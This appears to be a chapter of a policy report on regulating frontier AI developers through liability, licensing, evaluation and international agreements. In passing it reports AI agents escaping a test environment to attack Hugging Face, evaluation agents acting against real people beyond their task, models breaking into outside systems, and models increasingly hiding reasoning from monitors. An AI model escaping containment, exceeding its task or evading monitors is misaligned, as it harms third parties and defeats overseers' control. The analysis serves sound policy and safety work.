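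All this depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose if there is no liability behind it. If courts decided that developers weren't responsible for a terrorist's use of their models, a policy covering that liability would be cheap and the insurer would have little reason to inspect anything, a weakness Friedman's scheme shares.

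### Could developers police one another?

Joint liability works best when the group is small and its members can see what the others do, exclude a careless member, and pay if held liable.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Fishing sectors | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group | 26 companies in 2011 | Depends on the sector | About five in the United States |
| Members can observe one another | Yes, through INPO | Partly, through catch records | Poorly, because research is secret |
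| Members can exclude one another | In effect, through insurance and the NRC | Yes, by expulsion | No |
| Members can pay | Up to the legal limit | Usually, partly from later allowances | For a moderate disaster, but not for the worst |

Developers do well only on the first condition. With five companies, each would pay about a fifth of a shared bill, compared with about 1% for each reactor in the nuclear scheme. Inspectors on loan from rivals would help developers monitor one another, but they might also learn what a competitor will release next year. This is less of a problem in nuclear power, where an engineer visiting another company's plant sees a familiar design. A mutual would do better to use permanent inspectors and bar them from working for a developer for some time after they leave.

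Excluding a firm is harder still, because OpenAI can't expel xAI from the industry. A mutual insurer could refuse to insure xAI, but that would stop it only if the law made insurance a condition of a licence. The nuclear industry's most effective pressure worked this way, because an operator without the mutual's insurance would break the NRC's rules. Joint liability can therefore supplement a licensing body but not replace it.

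Companies differ in how much they could pay. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Using 2025 figures, he judges that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive an extra debt of that size, that smaller start-ups could not, and that the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors gave them more money. These judgements date quickly, since Trout used a value of about $60 billion for Anthropic, but its investors valued it at $183 billion by September 2025.

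Making firms liable for one another would make little difference in the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. If a model helped to cause an epidemic on that scale, developers and their insurers together could pay only a small part of the cost, so their expected loss would be far below the public's, however the law divided it. If AI escaped human control altogether, there might be no courts left to enforce liability.

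One remedy is to penalize companies for near misses instead of waiting for a disaster. Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to an uninsurable catastrophe. Legislators could go further and fine every developer when any model breaks into an outside computer system, as several models did in 2026. But developers would then all have a reason to hide such incidents. A group penalty would therefore need investigators who don't depend on the companies' own reports, and a much heavier penalty for concealment.

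### Should the careful pay for the careless?

Suppose company A tests its models for months, admits inspectors and funds safety research that everyone uses. Company C does none of this and causes a disaster. Penalizing A for it seems plainly unjust, since most people think nobody should be penalized for what someone else did.

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson defended group penalties in *Collective Sanctions* (2003), arguing that they needn't imply that every member is to blame. A government may penalise the group because its members can identify and restrain a wrongdoer more easily than officials can. In medieval England, men belonged to groups of about ten, and the Crown fined the group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime. Modern employers pay for injuries their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong, which gives employers a reason to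 hire and supervise people properly.

Levinson's argument is persuasive where the group can control its members. An employer can dismiss a reckless driver, but A can't dismiss C's chief executive or inspect C's data centres. If the law gives A no power over C, fining A won't make C safer, and Levinson's reason for the fine no longer applies. Legislators who want developers to answer for one another must therefore give them the right to inspect one another and a way to have a dangerous rival stopped.

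Effectiveness can't be the only test, though. A government could probably deter some criminals by jailing their parents, but that would still be wrong. A company fined for another company's conduct has a weaker complaint than a jailed parent, because the fine takes money rather than liberty, and takes it from shareholders, who can spread their investments. But a large enough fine would put A's employees out of work, and might destroy the company that did the most useful safety research.

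Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish this kind of collective responsibility, which ignores fault, from shared responsibility, in which each party answers for its own part. They suggest that a company could have a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. A developer that knew of a rival's dangerous flaw and kept silent would be liable for its own silence. This is much fairer, but it could encourage developers to learn as little as possible about one another, so they also need a duty to take part in inspections.

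Joint liability is also harder to justify when the payment is a punishment rather than a contribution. In the nuclear scheme, having to pay up to $158 million per reactor does not imply that an operator did anything wrong. Operators know the limit in advance and accept it as a cost of running a reactor. In the three-company example, by contrast, the rule that made everyone careful charged each company for the whole harm and sent most of the money to the treasury. The version of joint liability with the best incentives is therefore also the hardest to justify to a careful company.

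A capped contribution is easier to defend. When C can't pay, somebody else has to bear the loss. The victims did nothing to cause it and earned nothing from the industry, whereas A chose to enter a dangerous business and profited from it. A has a fair complaint against C, but the victims' claim to compensation is stronger than A's claim to keep the money.

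## What could defeat the regulator?

All three forms of collective obligation need a public body that can find out what developers are doing and is willing to stop them. Even if Congress gave that body excellent powers, it could fail. Its officials might know too little or gradually adopt the companies' views. The government might want powerful AI more than it wants safe AI, and some developers would be beyond the regulator's reach.

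### What companies let outsiders see

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A regulator would need to know this, because at the new pace as much progress happens during a three-month review as used to happen during a six-month one.

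Outsiders can't check how METR reached its figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up research would make the race worse. A public regulator could read everything and publish only its conclusions. Rivals would then have to trust the regulator rather than Anthropic's choice of what to remove.

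When access depends on a company's consent, the company can also grant less than it promised. Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. A law could prevent this by giving evaluators a right of access that companies cannot narrow.

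Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

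OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality policy while helping an evaluator. Either way, other employees now have a reason to say less. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it doesn't clearly protect ordinary conversations with a private evaluator. A licensing law could let employees give the regulator's evaluators any information relevant to safety, even if their contracts forbid it, and require the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

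Reporting duties can fail because the company itself doesn't know what happened. On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026)). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking for about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that the agents had escaped from their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery achieves little if the company doesn't discover them. Regulators should therefore also take reports from victims and cloud-computing companies, and require developers to keep activity logs that their models can't alter.

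### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's test had so few tasks hard enough for this model that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law had required stronger safeguards for models with time horizons above 24 hours, nobody could have determined from this result whether Opus 4.6 needed them.

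METR has since built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so a test that takes a year to design may be out of date by the time it is ready.

Finding specialists to attempt new benchmark tasks, and waiting for them to finish, is harder than paying them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost upwards of a million dollars. A levy on developers could easily cover that.

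Tasks that need judgement are even harder to assess, because a computer can't mark them automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is mildly reassuring about the models, but it also means that the regulator would need experts to judge how well a model chooses a promising direction for research, which is one of the abilities it cares about most, and experts can disagree.

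The law can allow for poor measurements by deciding in advance whether uncertainty counts against the developer. It could treat a model as above the threshold whenever the upper end of the estimate is above it. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed the stronger safeguards until its developer produced better evidence. The rule would also apply to some harmless models, but it would give companies a reason to help pay for good tests.

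Evidence about safeguards can go out of date too. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while working. The UK AI Security Institute tracks how well such monitoring works when it tests models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. A safety case that relies on monitoring might therefore become unsound within months. Licences should list the facts they depend on and lapse if those facts change.

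Testing can itself go wrong. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI handled this responsibly, but during such a pause a licensing body with only one qualified tester would have to stop issuing decisions or approve models without those tests, so it needs at least two.

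### How companies win over their regulators

Regulatory capture is easier when officials can't check a company's claims and come to depend on them. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviews record opinions and don't measure how often capture happens, but they suggest that a ban on gifts and bribes would miss most of the danger.

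AI companies and their backers also spend heavily on elections. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026. Politicians therefore hear competing views, though mostly from people who own or run AI companies.

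The evidence on staff who move between regulators and companies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more bank regulators left to work for banks when enforcement was strict, perhaps because strict rules made their expertise more valuable. An AI regulator needs people who have built frontier models. It could pay them well and bar them for a year or two from joining a company whose application they had judged.

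The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient aircraft that Airbus was already selling. The MAX's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

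A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and that key FAA officials didn't know. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the regulator.

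Congress responded in December 2020 by keeping delegation but tightening it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems like MCAS. An AI law could start with similar rules. The private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would at least work outside the developer. But the regulator should have its own staff assess the newest and least understood dangers, and should review a model again whenever the developer changes it after the tests, as Boeing changed MCAS.

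### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote the best-known attack on licensing, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He distinguishes having a model's weights from using the model through a restricted service like ChatGPT. People with the weights can modify the model, study it and use it to build a better one. He argues that if AI becomes very powerful, licensing would reserve that advantage for a few companies. Others would try to steal the weights, and people who wanted power would seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board. New competitors would need the board's permission to catch up.

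Supporters of licensing reply that thresholds exempt small firms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, for example, that the Great American AI Act's duties on large developers would start at $500 million of annual revenue. This answers part of the objection, because a start-up can grow for years without a licence. But if a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork, it takes 4% of revenue from a company just over the threshold and 0.04% from one with $50 billion. The burden would fall hardest on the firms most likely to challenge the leaders. A regulator can reduce it by charging fees in proportion to revenue, publishing its test methods and deciding applications by a fixed date.

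Thresholds do nothing about Howard's deeper worry, the gap in power between those who hold the best models and everyone else. METR's findings at Anthropic support his prediction that companies would use their own models to pull ahead. But the cost of computing power and the secrecy of research are enough to cause this without licences. An agency that could inspect internal models would know more about the companies' power than the public does now.

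Howard also thought developing a model couldn't be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against relying on that distinction between development and use, since the agents were running experimental models in OpenAI's research environment. His proposal to regulate risky uses and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure is sensible, but it wouldn't have covered that case. His argument about the board is stronger. The board's power makes published rules and court review more important, and it should also have to give reasons for each refusal.

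### The government as customer

Governments have their own interests in the AI they regulate. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

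Courts have divided over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

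The military has a serious argument, because no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment during a war. But a safety regulator would want developers to keep that power, since a developer that can't restrict a model after delivery can't correct a dangerous fault. If one government both buys the models and licenses them, officials may settle this conflict in the buyer's favour. They may also go easy on a company they depend on, or use a licence to punish one that refuses a contract. Other developers would learn from either that caution can lose them the government's business.

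In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The three leading AI bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. An independent agency would be better. Congress would still have to decide whether the regulator should cover military work, which the EU AI Act exempts altogether. A broad exemption would let a developer do its riskiest research under a defence contract, so inspectors with security clearances should check that work too.

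### Abroad, in public and behind closed doors

A developer can't escape a well-written law just by moving its headquarters. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and an American law could do the same. A developer could still give up the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept an image-processing model out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. But few developers could afford to give up the American market, and moving large data centres takes years.

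Developers can hide internal work more easily than a public release. Even if a licence covers training and internal use, officials can't inspect a project they don't know about. Cloud companies and chip suppliers should therefore report very large computing projects, so that the regulator doesn't depend on developers to declare them.

Models with published weights are the hardest to control. In AISI's comparison of cyberattack skills, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

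Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%. So a developer outside any American licensing law took a real precaution but still gave everyone a far better hacking tool than before, and no regulator can recall the weights.

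The availability of open models limits how strict a national rule can be. The AI Futures Project suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If open models are as close behind in research as they are in hacking, that rule would leave American researchers with weaker tools than anyone could download in Beijing. A two-month review would preserve most of the time between the release of a leading model and that of a comparable open one. Governments can use the remaining time to repair software and prepare hospitals before a dangerous skill becomes freely available.

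### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Countries face the same problem as companies. Each loses out by slowing its own industry, while the added safety benefits everyone, and each fears that others will get ahead. At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that deregulating to beat China makes sense only if three assumptions are true, and rejects all three: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation a lot, and that the lead makes the country safer overall.

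On the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. AISI's figures also suggest that leads are short. But this doesn't show that delay is harmless, because the same delay uses up a larger share of a short lead. METR's findings also support a counterargument that Abiri didn't address in 2025. If AI doubles the speed of research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of fading.

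His second claim is true of some rules. He cites a review of environmental regulation which found that it generally has little effect on competitiveness. But a pollution filter only adds expense, whereas waiting for a licence would delay AI companies that are racing each other. He also writes that investment flows towards regulated markets, but this doesn't fit AI well. Private AI investment in the United States was about $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's, although China had more binding rules.

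Abiri is most persuasive on the third. A country gains nothing from a lead if its own model causes the disaster, or if somebody steals the weights. Rules that make companies protect their weights take little time to follow and help preserve the lead. The China argument therefore counts against long pauses by one country, but hardly against security rules, incident reports or a review measured in weeks.

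### Fifty laboratories or one ceiling

American states have a milder version of the same problem. A state that passes a strict law risks losing jobs to its neighbours, while people everywhere share the protection. A federal law would remove that risk, but it could replace a strict state rule with a lax national one.

For three years, the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum.

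California's suit against OpenAI shows why the states' role is worth keeping, since a state rather than a federal agency took the company to court on the public's behalf in November. The Attorney General used general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so a ban on state AI laws might not have stopped the case. Companies have a fair complaint if 50 states demand 50 different kinds of test. Congress could address it by setting a national format for tests and reports while letting states demand higher standards.

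### Paris and the United Nations

No government has authority over all countries, so they have to bind themselves. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which would be useful. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory that decided testing was inappropriate could skip it without breaking its promise. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

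Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His proposal could eventually cover the countries that stayed out of the Paris Call, but at present it binds nobody. A Secretary-General can't impose duties on governments, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

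Countries have sometimes used trade restrictions to press others to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join, so outsiders risked losing export markets. It took effect only once countries responsible for at least two thirds of global consumption had ratified it, so early members knew they wouldn't be acting alone. An AI treaty could similarly restrict the sale of advanced chips to countries that refused inspections. This would work less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, than against most other countries.

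### When one developer stays outside

Suppose a law covers four of five developers and cuts each one's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. The risks are independent, and the fifth developer carries on as before.

| Who is covered | Risk of each covered developer | Risk of each uncovered developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None covered | 1% | 4.9% |
| Four of five | 0.2% | 1% | 1.8% |
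| Four of five, and the fifth takes more risks | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| All five | 0.2% | None uncovered | 1.0% |

The incomplete law achieves about four fifths of the reduction in risk that a complete one would. The developer outside the law would have to quadruple its own risk to cancel that benefit. It might take more risks if it gained the other developers' customers, but in Gan's main case, rivals slowed down slightly when one developer held back.

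The calculation is too optimistic for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist needs only one careless developer. Covering only some developers works much better against accidents and loss of control than against misuse.

It also matters which developer stays outside the rule. If the outsider is six months behind, the others can test their models for two months and still be ahead, and the public gets some time to prepare for what the outsider will release. If the outsider is in the lead, two months of testing by the others extend that lead, and the covered companies will press the government to relax the rule. Lawmakers can wait to cover a developer that is small or far behind, but they need to cover the leader from the start.
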